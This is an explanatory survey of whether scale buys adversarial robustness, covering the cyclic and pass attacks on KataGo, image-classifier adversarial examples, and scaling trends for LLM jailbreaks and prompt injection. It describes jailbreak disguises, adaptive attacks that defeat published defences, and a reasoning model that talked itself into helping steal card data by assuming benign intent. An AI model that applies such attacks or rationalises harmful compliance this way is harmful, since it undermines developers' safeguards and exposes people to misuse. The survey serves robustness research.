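# Whether scale buys adversarial robustness in Go, vision and language models

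## What scale and robustness mean, and how each is measured

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep giving correct or acceptable outputs when an opponent chooses the inputs to make it fail. The subject took shape in image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes a person could hardly see could make neural networks mislabel pictures they had labelled correctly. The paper called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and researchers have since found counterparts in speech recognition, game-playing programs and language models.

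AI systems have become far more capable, largely because developers built larger networks and trained them on more data with more computing power. A system that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs might also leave fewer for an attacker to find. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because "scale" and "robustness" each cover several quantities that do not always increase together.

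### Average-case and worst-case performance

Average-case performance is how well a system does on ordinary inputs, while worst-case performance is how well it does on inputs chosen to make it fail.

In Go, the program KataGo beats human professionals, which is an average-case result. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that loses to amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Image recognition allows a cleaner comparison because the experimenter can control the size of the disturbance. Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits in random noise until people could hardly read them, and the network still labelled about half of them correctly. Changes roughly a sixteenth as large, but chosen to mislead the network, reduced its accuracy to zero. For a chatbot, the average case might be a harmful request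 in plain words, and the worst case is whatever wording gets an answer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found that a Qwen2.5 chat model with 14 billion parameters refused about 98% of plainly worded harmful requests.

Average performance and robustness can differ greatly because an attacker searches for inputs that cause failure instead of sampling them at random. A flaw that affects one input in a million barely changes average performance, but an attacker who finds that input can use it to win every time.

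### What counts as scale

Researchers most often measure a model's scale by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Pythia, a family of open language models used in many scaling experiments, ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The amount of training data is a separate quantity. All Pythia models were trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the newer Qwen2.5 models were trained on 18 trillion.

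Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For language models, a rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, apply this rule to a Llama model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens and get about 4 × 10²² operations. Pythia models all train on the same data, so the larger ones also use more training compute. Comparing them therefore cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of compute.

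Inference compute is the computation a system uses while answering or choosing a move. In Go the unit is the visit, one step of the search a program runs before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without any search plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and that the same network with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best humans.

Researchers measure ability itself with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) statistically combines many of them to place models on one numerical scale, including models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

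Size and compute used to be fair proxies for ability. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) took 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Later stages of training have made size and compute less reliable measures of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, was roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Pretraining loss does not reflect that stage at all, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing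 the frontier*.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) use OpenAI's figures for 13 models to calculate that loss has also fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. An experiment that compares small and large models from one family therefore measures the effect of size, and its result may not hold for ability that developers gained in other ways.

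### Measuring robustness in three domains

No useful system withstands every conceivable attacker, so a measurement has to state what the attacker may see and do.

The measure of robustness in Go is the win rate of an adversary, a program trained to beat one particular opponent, the victim. Wang and colleagues let their adversary evaluate the network of its victim, KataGo, on any position but not see the network's parameters. During play, the adversary could only place stones or pass. The victim did not learn from its losses. Win rate alone cannot distinguish an exploit from better play, since a stronger KataGo, trained for longer, could in principle also beat the victim. The team therefore also measured the computation used to train the adversary, and looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary.

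For image classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them within a set limit. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The usual limit lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or 8/255 of the range. The limit is small so that the true label should stay the same. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard on which the attacker knows everything about the network.

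Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require proving that no successful δ exists, which takes too much computation for networks of practical size. RobustBench instead runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that withstood the earlier ones, and counts the pictures that withstand all four. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it. The leaderboard also scores classifiers on distortions like those that occur naturally, but no opponent chooses these, so the score measures average-case performance. Bartoldson and colleagues put accuracy in early 2024 at nearly 100% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and barely more than 70% under attack.

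For language models, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. Some attackers can see the model's parameters, some only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and some only the finished text.

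When comparing models of different sizes, Howe and colleagues count a case only if the model handled it correctly before the attack. Otherwise, a weak model's ordinary errors would look like successful attacks. For example, the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model they tested refused only about 56% of harmful requests even without an attack.

Text has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit. Howe and colleagues' attacks only add a short string of tokens to the input, while people who write jailbreaks may reword all of it. Success rates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. They also leave out how much computation the attacker used, which *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tries to account for.

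### Adversarial training and adaptive attacks

The main defense in all three domains is adversarial training: attack the system, add the successful attacks to its training material with the correct answers attached, retrain, and attack again. An early version appears in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who cut a digit classifier's error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard mathematical form:

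min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the set S of allowed changes, that maximizes the loss L, the penalty for a wrong answer. In the outer part, the defender chooses the parameters θ that minimize this worst-case loss on average (E) over the data. If the defender could solve the whole problem and bring the loss close to zero, no allowed attack would work. In practice the inner search is only approximate, so training protects against the attacks that the search can find.

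In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues add 200 new attacks on the current model to a growing pool, then retrain the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. Generating the attacks takes a lot of extra compute. For image classifiers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a typical adversarial training step takes nine times as much compute as a normal one.

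How well a defense appears to work depends heavily on whether the attacker could respond to it. A fixed attack predates the defense, as when a tester reuses prompts that worked on older models to test a new one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defender has completely specified the defense, using knowledge of it. The paper also recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. Suppose one attack breaks 50 of 100 images and a second breaks the other 50. The classifier's robust accuracy would be 50% against either attack alone but 0% against both.

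In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 published defenses, even though the designers had tried to test their defenses adaptively. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defenses for language models, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations had found rates near zero for the majority. Weak tests can also produce a misleading trend with model size. A large new model may do well on a fixed list of prompts because its developers trained on that list, or because the prompts exploited quirks of an older model.

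### How to read a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates performance to scale. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is model size, data or compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of scale gets below, and A and α are positive constants. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

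log(L − L∞) = log A − α · log C

which is a straight line with slope −α. On a log-log plot, equal distances along an axis stand for equal multiplications, so a straight line means that ten times the compute always shrinks the excess loss by the same factor. A line can look encouraging and still describe very slow progress. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would leave 89% of the excess loss in place, and halving it would take about a million times the compute.

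*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found relations of this type for parameters, data and compute, which made the average-case performance of larger models predictable. These relations do not show how robustness changes with scale. Performance on some tasks gets worse with size. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, mention that larger models more often gave wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions.

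The slope of a robustness scaling law often describes how fast the required compute grows. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on adversarially trained Pythia classifiers and found that the compute needed to push attack success below 10% grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.60. A model ten times as large thus needs about four times as much compute for defensive training (the 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 6 times). Attack success rates cannot follow a power law indefinitely, since they cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Researchers often plot them on a logit scale, which stretches both ends, so that a fall from 50% to 9% covers about the same distance as a fall from 9% to 1%.

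### Three meanings of the question

Whether scale improves robustness can mean, first, whether larger systems are any harder to attack. To test this, an experimenter keeps the attack and its budget constant, varies the size of the model and checks whether the attack succeeds less often on larger models.

It can also mean whether robustness keeps pace with ability. This is a stricter standard, because a more capable model is a more attractive target and can do more damage once subverted. Canale offers one way to make this precise, using model size N as a proxy for ability. If the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target grows as N^α and the developer's budget grows in proportion to N, the share of the budget that goes to safety shrinks when α is below 1 and grows when α is above 1. The exponent of 0.60 is favorable, but it applies to small classifiers facing one kind of attack, and Canale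 makes no claim about frontier models.

The last meaning covers attackers whose compute also grows. In *Scaling Trends*, Howe and colleagues plot the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 means that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must also double its own to keep the same success rate. With a slope of one half, the attacker only has to double its compute when the defender quadruples its own.

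A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose breaking a small model takes $100 of computing and breaking a model ten times its size takes $300. The larger model is harder to attack, but its resistance has grown much less than its size. If attackers' budgets have also risen tenfold, it is in more danger than the small one was. Canale's survey of published results on jailbreaks and adversarial robustness includes cases where robustness worsens with size, improves or stays flat. Some of that disagreement probably arises because the experiments tested different things under the same name.

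Researchers have drawn three broad conclusions from this evidence. The first is that ability does not bring robustness, and even a superhuman system can still have weaknesses that a much weaker opponent can exploit. The second is that more capable models are harder to attack, at least when the attacker's abilities stay the same. The third is that robustness depends more on how developers train a system than on its size.

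## The view that ability does not bring robustness: the case from Go

The argument that ability does not bring robustness relies largely on evidence from the board game Go. Earlier researchers had trained adversaries to beat simulated humanoid robots, but the robots performed below human level and might have lost only because they lacked skill. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack on KataGo as a way to settle that doubt. KataGo plays far above human level, so a lack of skill could not explain its losses to a weak player.

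Wang and colleagues carried out the attack. Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the attack, then tried to build Go programs that could withstand it.

### Why Go should favor robustness

Go looks like an easy place to achieve robustness. KataGo is very strong, and the attacker has few options: on each turn it can place a stone on one of at most 361 points or pass, whereas someone attacking even a small CIFAR-10 picture can adjust about 3,000 color values at once. Tseng and colleagues add that Go is adversarial by nature, since every training game is against an opponent trying to win. Robustness also need not reduce ordinary playing strength, because a perfect player would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit. For images, by contrast, some researchers have argued that classifiers must give up accuracy on ordinary pictures to become robust.

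Theory gives some support to this optimism. In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees the best result a player can secure against a perfect opponent, so no adversary can exploit it. Idealized forms of self-play provably converge to such a strategy. Real self-play can instead cycle among strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every choice loses to another. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and others that games like Go have fewer such cycles among stronger players, which would mean KataGo is strong enough to avoid them.

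Nobody can calculate how exploitable KataGo really is, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. An adversary that beats it gives a lower bound.

### How KataGo learns, and how an adversary learns to beat it

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position as input and produces two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations and adds one position per visit. At each of its own turns within the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest score

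V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

where V(c) is the average value of the positions already explored after c, P(c) is the probability that the policy gives to c, N is the number of positions explored from the current one, n(c) is the number explored after c, and α is a constant. V(c) favors moves that have looked good so far. The rest of the formula favors moves that the policy rates highly but the search has barely explored.

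Training then adjusts the policy to match the moves that the search preferred, and the value to match the result of the game. The network learns some of what the search found, so the next search starts from a better network and play improves. But nearly all the positions come from games between copies of the same program, so the network gets little practice in situations that neither copy would bring about.

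Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by freezing KataGo and having a new network play against it. The new network learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It used the same kind of tree search as KataGo, except that on KataGo's turns the search drew a move from KataGo's policy. The adversary could therefore find moves that work against KataGo even if they would fail against a sensible player.

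The adversary began with random parameters and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo. It therefore trained first against early, weak versions and moved on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. After it reached the strongest version, the researchers gradually increased KataGo's search. The adversary won with a network of about 1 million parameters, compared with 47 million for the KataGo network it attacked.

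### The pass attack and the cyclic attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the team's estimate of KataGo's training compute. The adversary secures one corner and leaves stray stones across the rest of the board. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and under the scoring rules used, KataGo gets no points for areas that still contain enemy stones. After KataGo's last move in these games, its value output put its chance of winning above 99.5%.

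Human players would agree to remove the stray stones before counting, so some readers attributed the result to a quirk of the rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. Even so, the attack was easy to stop. The adversary could no longer exploit KataGo at 32 visits of search, and with a hand-written rule against early passing, KataGo lost none of 1,000 games. The rule created a smaller weakness, because passing is the right move in some positions.

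The team then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it learned the cyclic attack. In Go, connected stones of one color form a group, the empty points next to the group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them. In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then gradually encloses the ring from outside. A beginner could often save the ring, but KataGo's value output typically shows a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

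This adversary won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and still won most games when KataGo used ten million. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

A team member who was new to Go beat the same adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice rank. These results complete the cycle and show that the adversary's wins come from an exploit rather than better play.

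The attack also works on other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these systems, and the adversary's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. People can use the method against other programs with much more success. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest program on KGS, without a computer's help. Pelrine won again after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the other programs that lose to cyclic attacks.

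### Whether stronger networks are harder to beat

These results refute the claim that ability is sufficient for robustness, but some evidence from the same experiments suggests that ability does contribute. Wang and colleagues wrote a few crude opponents by hand, including one that plays random legal moves and one that plays at random near the edge of the board. An intermediate KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to both. The best of the crude opponents won 45% of games against the strongest network, and only when KataGo played black. Further training had evidently removed some simple weaknesses.

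The cyclic weakness did not go away in the same way. Tseng and colleagues trained two new Go networks of different designs and tested successive versions of each against the original cyclic adversary. Both became vulnerable early in training and lost to the adversary more often as they got better at ordinary Go.

A single fixed adversary is a limited test, because it learned to beat a mature KataGo and may have missed weaknesses peculiar to immature networks. A very early version of KataGo resisted this adversary fairly well. Wang and colleagues' Go expert attributed this to the early version's frequent, often unnecessary defensive moves, which sometimes saved a threatened group by accident. Stronger networks play fewer such moves. Self-play thus seems to remove mistakes that a similar opponent would punish, but it gives little protection against strategies such an opponent would never try.

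### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began to defend the program in December 2022. He selected positions from the adversary's games, added contrasting examples by hand, and had about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from them, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won 5.9% of its games against KataGo without search, down from 100%, and none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits.

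Wang and colleagues responded by training the adversary further against defended versions. After another 1,155 GPU-days, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues retrained a cyclic adversary against the December 2023 network, which had received over three times as much adversarial training. The adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

They also found another kind of attack, a "gift" adversary that developed from an early version that had not yet learned to attack rings. It won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to take one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo's network had the information it needed, because one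 of its inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids.

Wu offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' announcement of these results. Similar shapes occur fairly often in normal games, where the repetition rule makes no difference and the gift is harmless. The network's estimates for the gift positions do not change when the rule changes, which suggests that it overgeneralized from the harmless cases.

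In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary from May 2023 against the new network for 293 GPU-days. It learned to build larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. They summarize the episode as the old attack's win rate falling to 0%, then returning to 92% after retraining that used 8% as much compute as the defense.

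People could use some of these attacks too. Pelrine beat the December network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt with the large ring. The gift attack was harder to copy. Pelrine managed it against KataGo without search but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu had responded to each attack after someone else found it. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate attacks by training an adversary themselves. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it resisted the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it could beat the improved KataGo or reached a compute limit. During KataGo's training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play.

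KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against each adversary it trained on, and it stayed resistant to the earlier ones. The training also weakened its ordinary play, although robustness in Go may not inherently require this. At 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66% of its games to the undefended original, a gap of about 107 Elo rating points, but it was still well above human level.

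The ninth adversary, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its cumulative training compute was 26% of the victim's. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against Wu's December 2023 network, which it had never played, so the two separately built defenses shared some weaknesses.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, which varied in size, location and the shape of the group inside. A human player who can handle one version can almost certainly handle them all, but KataGo had to learn each version more or less separately.

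An outside attacker would not have the intermediate networks to train against, so the researchers also trained fresh adversaries against the final victim alone. Using 5% of the victim's compute, one adversary won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits. The adversary used 600 visits, so it may have won by searching more than its victim, but it still won 13% of games with no search at all. When the victim used 4,096 visits, this adversary won only 4% of games and another fresh adversary won 5%. Nine rounds of training therefore made KataGo considerably harder for a new adversary to beat when KataGo searched deeply.

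### Convolution, self-play and the vision transformer

Before these experiments, Wu had blamed the cyclic weakness partly on the network's design. KataGo is a convolutional neural network, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbors in each layer, so information from farther away must pass through many layers. In the discussion under *Go has been un-solved*, an essay about the attack, Wu suggested that the network counts liberties by passing totals along connected stones. That works for a group with branches, because the network counts each liberty once. Around a ring, the totals can return to where they started, and the network then counts the same liberties again, so a group in danger appears safe.

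Wu was more than 70% confident that the cause was some combination of this flaw and a shortage of examples, since large rings that are not already safe probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. Other evidence fits the idea that the ring itself is the problem. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which completed or broke a ring but barely affected the state of the game. A few parts of the network's 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions, and adversarial training changed those parts.

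The part about convolution can be tested with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer version from scratch on only its own self-play games. They estimate that it plays just below the best human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

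The transformer lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits to a cyclic adversary retrained against it. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The weakness therefore does not require convolution.

The result leaves open whether a much deeper transformer, with more steps in which to trace a large ring, would do better. Small boards provide a partial check because they demand less long-range reasoning, and the transformer still lost often on a 13×13 board. On an 11×11 board, the researchers constructed a position that Black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, but changing one stone to break the ring lowered that to 1.7%. Size and distance alone do not easily explain this error. Architecture may still affect how vulnerable a network is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via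 Transformer in Board Games* (2024) used the cyclic adversary to test a network that mixes convolutional and transformer designs. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. Both players have the same strengths and misjudgments, so if both overestimate the safety of rings, neither will learn to attack them. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, attributes the poor results of patches partly to the variety of rings, which differ in size, liberties, and the groups inside and around them. The number of combinations is enormous, but each adversary's search ends once it finds one or two that work, and lessons from ordinary Go do not carry over well enough to cover the rest.

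The nine-round experiment leaves some doubt about whether KataGo had too few examples or cannot generalize. Rings appeared far more often than in normal training, but for only 256 million of KataGo's roughly 12 billion training steps.

### What the attacks cost

The percentages in this debate have different denominators because Tseng and colleagues revised Wang and colleagues' estimate of KataGo's compute upward. The first row of the table and the 14% figure use the original estimate, and the other rows use Tseng and colleagues' figures. Unless a row says otherwise, the table gives the total compute used to train each adversary, including the earlier versions it was built from.

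| Attack | Attack compute (GPU-days) | Share, and what it is a share of | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass attack on 2022 KataGo | 20 | 0.13% of victim's training compute (15,881) | 99.9% without search |
| Cyclic attack on 2022 KataGo | 2,223 | 14% of victim's training compute (15,881), or 10% on the revised estimate (21,681) | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic attack on May 2023 KataGo | 3,378 | 13% of victim's training compute (25,888) | 47% at 4,096 visits |
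| Gift attack on December 2023 KataGo | 1,865 | 6% of victim's training compute (33,482) | 91% at 512 visits |
| Cyclic attack on December 2023 KataGo | 4,476 | 13% of victim's training compute (33,482) | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic attack on May 2024 KataGo | 3,671 | 9% of victim's training compute (41,511) | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| Same attack, counting only compute added since the original cyclic adversary | 1,448 | 8% of KataGo's compute since its defense began (18,412) | Same adversary |
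| Ninth adversary on its victim | 7,337 | 26% of victim's training compute, including the attacks it trained on (28,296) | 59% at 4,096 visits |
| Fresh adversary on the same victim | 1,401 | 5% of victim's training compute (28,296) | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Cyclic attack on the vision transformer | 2,632 | 467% of victim's training compute (563) | 78% at 65,536 visits |
| Same attack, counting only the retraining | 409 | 73% of victim's training compute (563) | Same adversary |

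An attack is interesting only if it takes well under 100% of the compute used to train the victim, because anyone with that much compute could train an equal player and win half the games. Most of the attacks on KataGo clearly meet this standard, but it is less clear that the attack on the vision transformer does, because the researchers trained that victim only briefly.

The 8% figure can mislead because it appears to compare the attacker's additional compute with all the compute KataGo's developers used after December 2022, nearly all of which went into ordinary self-play. If 0.3% of the developers' compute went into games from the special positions, the defense used about 55 GPU-days and the attack about 26 times as much. Direct measurements from the nine-round experiment give a similar ratio. The attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used for defensive training.

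Between the 2022 and May 2024 networks, KataGo's cumulative compute almost doubled. The compute needed for a successful cyclic attack rose by about 65%, and the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 75%. Two data points are too few to establish a scaling law, and the researchers stopped the later attack while its win rate was still rising. But attack compute as a fraction of KataGo's compute barely changed over two years in which KataGo became stronger and better defended.

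### Objections

The best argument for optimism is that defending against a known attack takes few resources. Tseng and colleagues themselves say that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. But someone has to find the attacks first. Wu could start from games that the researchers supplied, whereas a defender working alone would also have to search for attacks. That defender would need to find most of the usable weaknesses, while an attacker needs only one. Whether the collection can be large enough depends on how well the program generalizes from one attack to the next, and so far it has generalized poorly. More efficient ways of generating varied attacks would help the defender even if generalization did not improve.

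A related objection is that defended programs take more compute to beat, and that the amount needed might eventually become prohibitive. In 2023 Wang and colleagues roughly extrapolated that a 90% win rate against the defended KataGo would take about 10,000 GPU-days, compared with about 1,200 for a similar result against the undefended one. That forecast probably overstated the protection. The attack on the May 2024 network started from the 2023 adversary and reached a 75% win rate after 293 more GPU-days, although that network had a different design.

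The fresh adversaries' failure at 4,096 visits is better evidence for the defense, but it does not show that a successful attack would take a prohibitive amount of compute. The original cyclic adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved, so a stalled attack may not have reached its limit. The ninth adversary's wins at 65,536 visits show that weaknesses remained.

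One could also object that the contest is unfair. KataGo stays frozen while the adversary plays about a million games against it and consults KataGo's network at will. A human champion might also lose under these conditions, though nobody can run that experiment. *Go has been un-solved* doubts that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would lose this way, and expects that only another top player could use any flaws such a study revealed.

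Tseng and colleagues propose a test of human robustness, which a program fails if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at a few well-chosen moves, could consistently and deliberately get a much better result. Every defended program failed, because an amateur can avoid the losing blunders virtually every time. Attacking a program that does not learn during the contest is realistic for software that many people can download, though a defense that kept learning might do better.

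Wang and colleagues also allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The programs known to lose to cyclic attacks learned in broadly similar ways, so their losses are not independent evidence. Other training methods might leave fewer weaknesses. Some keep a varied population of opponents, and others aim more directly at a Nash equilibrium, as successful programs for poker and Stratego have done. No one has yet shown that such a method produces a superhuman Go program that can withstand a newly trained adversary.

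KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues left these networks out of their tests because they would have had to modify their attack software. Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on those networks or any later KataGo release, so it is unknown whether they still have the cyclic weakness.

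## The view that more able models are harder to attack: the case from language models

The adversary that beat KataGo had trained against it for months of computing time. Most people who attack a chatbot write a prompt, read the reply and try again, and a model's ability seems to help it more against attackers like these. Early evidence came from a 2022 study by Ganguli and others, cited by Howe and colleagues, in which larger language models better resisted human red-teamers, people who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The study covered only three model sizes, too few to establish a clear trend. Researchers have since used language models as the attackers, which lets them test hundreds of pairings of attacker and target.

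### Why ability might help the defender

A jailbreak usually disguises a request that the model would refuse in plain words. The attacker may present it as fiction or research, bury it in technical language, or lead up to it through a series of harmless messages. A model that has only learned to refuse when certain words appear will miss many of these disguises. A more able model may work out what the user wants and what the answer could be used for. It may also apply its rules more consistently, including to wordings its safety training didn't cover, and keep track of where a long conversation is heading. If it reasons before answering, it can compare the request with its rules.

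But a model can understand a request and still fail to refuse it. *Self-Jailbreaking* describes reasoning models that became less safe after further training on only harmless mathematics or programming problems. Asked how to steal credit card data from a shop, one such model considered the user's intent but supposed, without any evidence in the request, that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses. Ability also makes some attacks possible, since a request written in cipher works only on a model that can decode it. Whether the benefits of greater ability outweigh these drawbacks is an empirical question.

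### Attack success and the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on this question, testing more than 500 pairs of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. The attackers were language models of various families and sizes, using methods that mimic human red-teamers. More able models were better attackers, but success dropped sharply once the target was more able than the attacker.

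The team measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects. Subtracting one score from another would be a poor measure of the difference between two models, because the same number of points means more near the top. A model that improves from 50% to 55% has removed a tenth of its errors, while one that improves from 90% to 95% has removed half of them. The logit scale allows for this:

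logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a correct answer. A score of 0.50 has a logit of 0, and the steps from 0.50 to 0.55 and from 0.90 to 0.95 are 0.20 and 0.75 on this scale. The capability gap δ is the attacker's logit minus the target's:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

A negative gap means that the target is more able. The predicted attack success rate then follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

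success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + b))

The slope k sets how quickly the success rate changes with the gap δ, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally able. On the logit scale, the curve is the straight line kδ + b.

Suppose the attacker scores 0.62 on MMLU-Pro and the target 0.80. Their logits are 0.49 and 1.39, so the gap δ is about −0.90. With illustrative values of k = 1.5 and b = 0, kδ + b is −1.35 and the predicted success rate is 21%, compared with 50% for an attacker as able as the target. With a slope of 3, the same gap would give 6%. In either case the decline is smooth, with no sudden drop when the target overtakes the attacker.

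The reported R-squared for this relationship is 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect fit. That is a close fit for something as erratic as jailbreaking, but it excludes four early Llama models. The omission matters in this debate because if a developer can train a family of models so that it does not fit the curve, ability is only one of the things that determine how well a model resists attack.

General ability may also be an imperfect measure of an attacker's skill. Attackers' success correlated with high scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, which suggests that understanding people helps in manipulating a model. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

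### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues use the same curve to predict that attackers of fixed ability, including humans, will become less effective. Human ability changes very little from one year to the next while models keep improving, so a human red-teamer's ability relative to the newest model should steadily decline.

Suppose a skilled human is equivalent to an attacker that scores 0.90. With the illustrative values above, that person would succeed 77% of the time against a target that scores 0.80, 50% against one that scores 0.90, and 25% against one that scores 0.95. The last two targets differ by only five points, but the stronger one makes half as many mistakes.

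If the forecast is right, developers will have trouble interpreting their own tests. When human testers fail to break a new model, the model may be robust, or the testers may not be skilled enough to find flaws that a better attacker would. Human red-teaming would become least informative for the most capable models.

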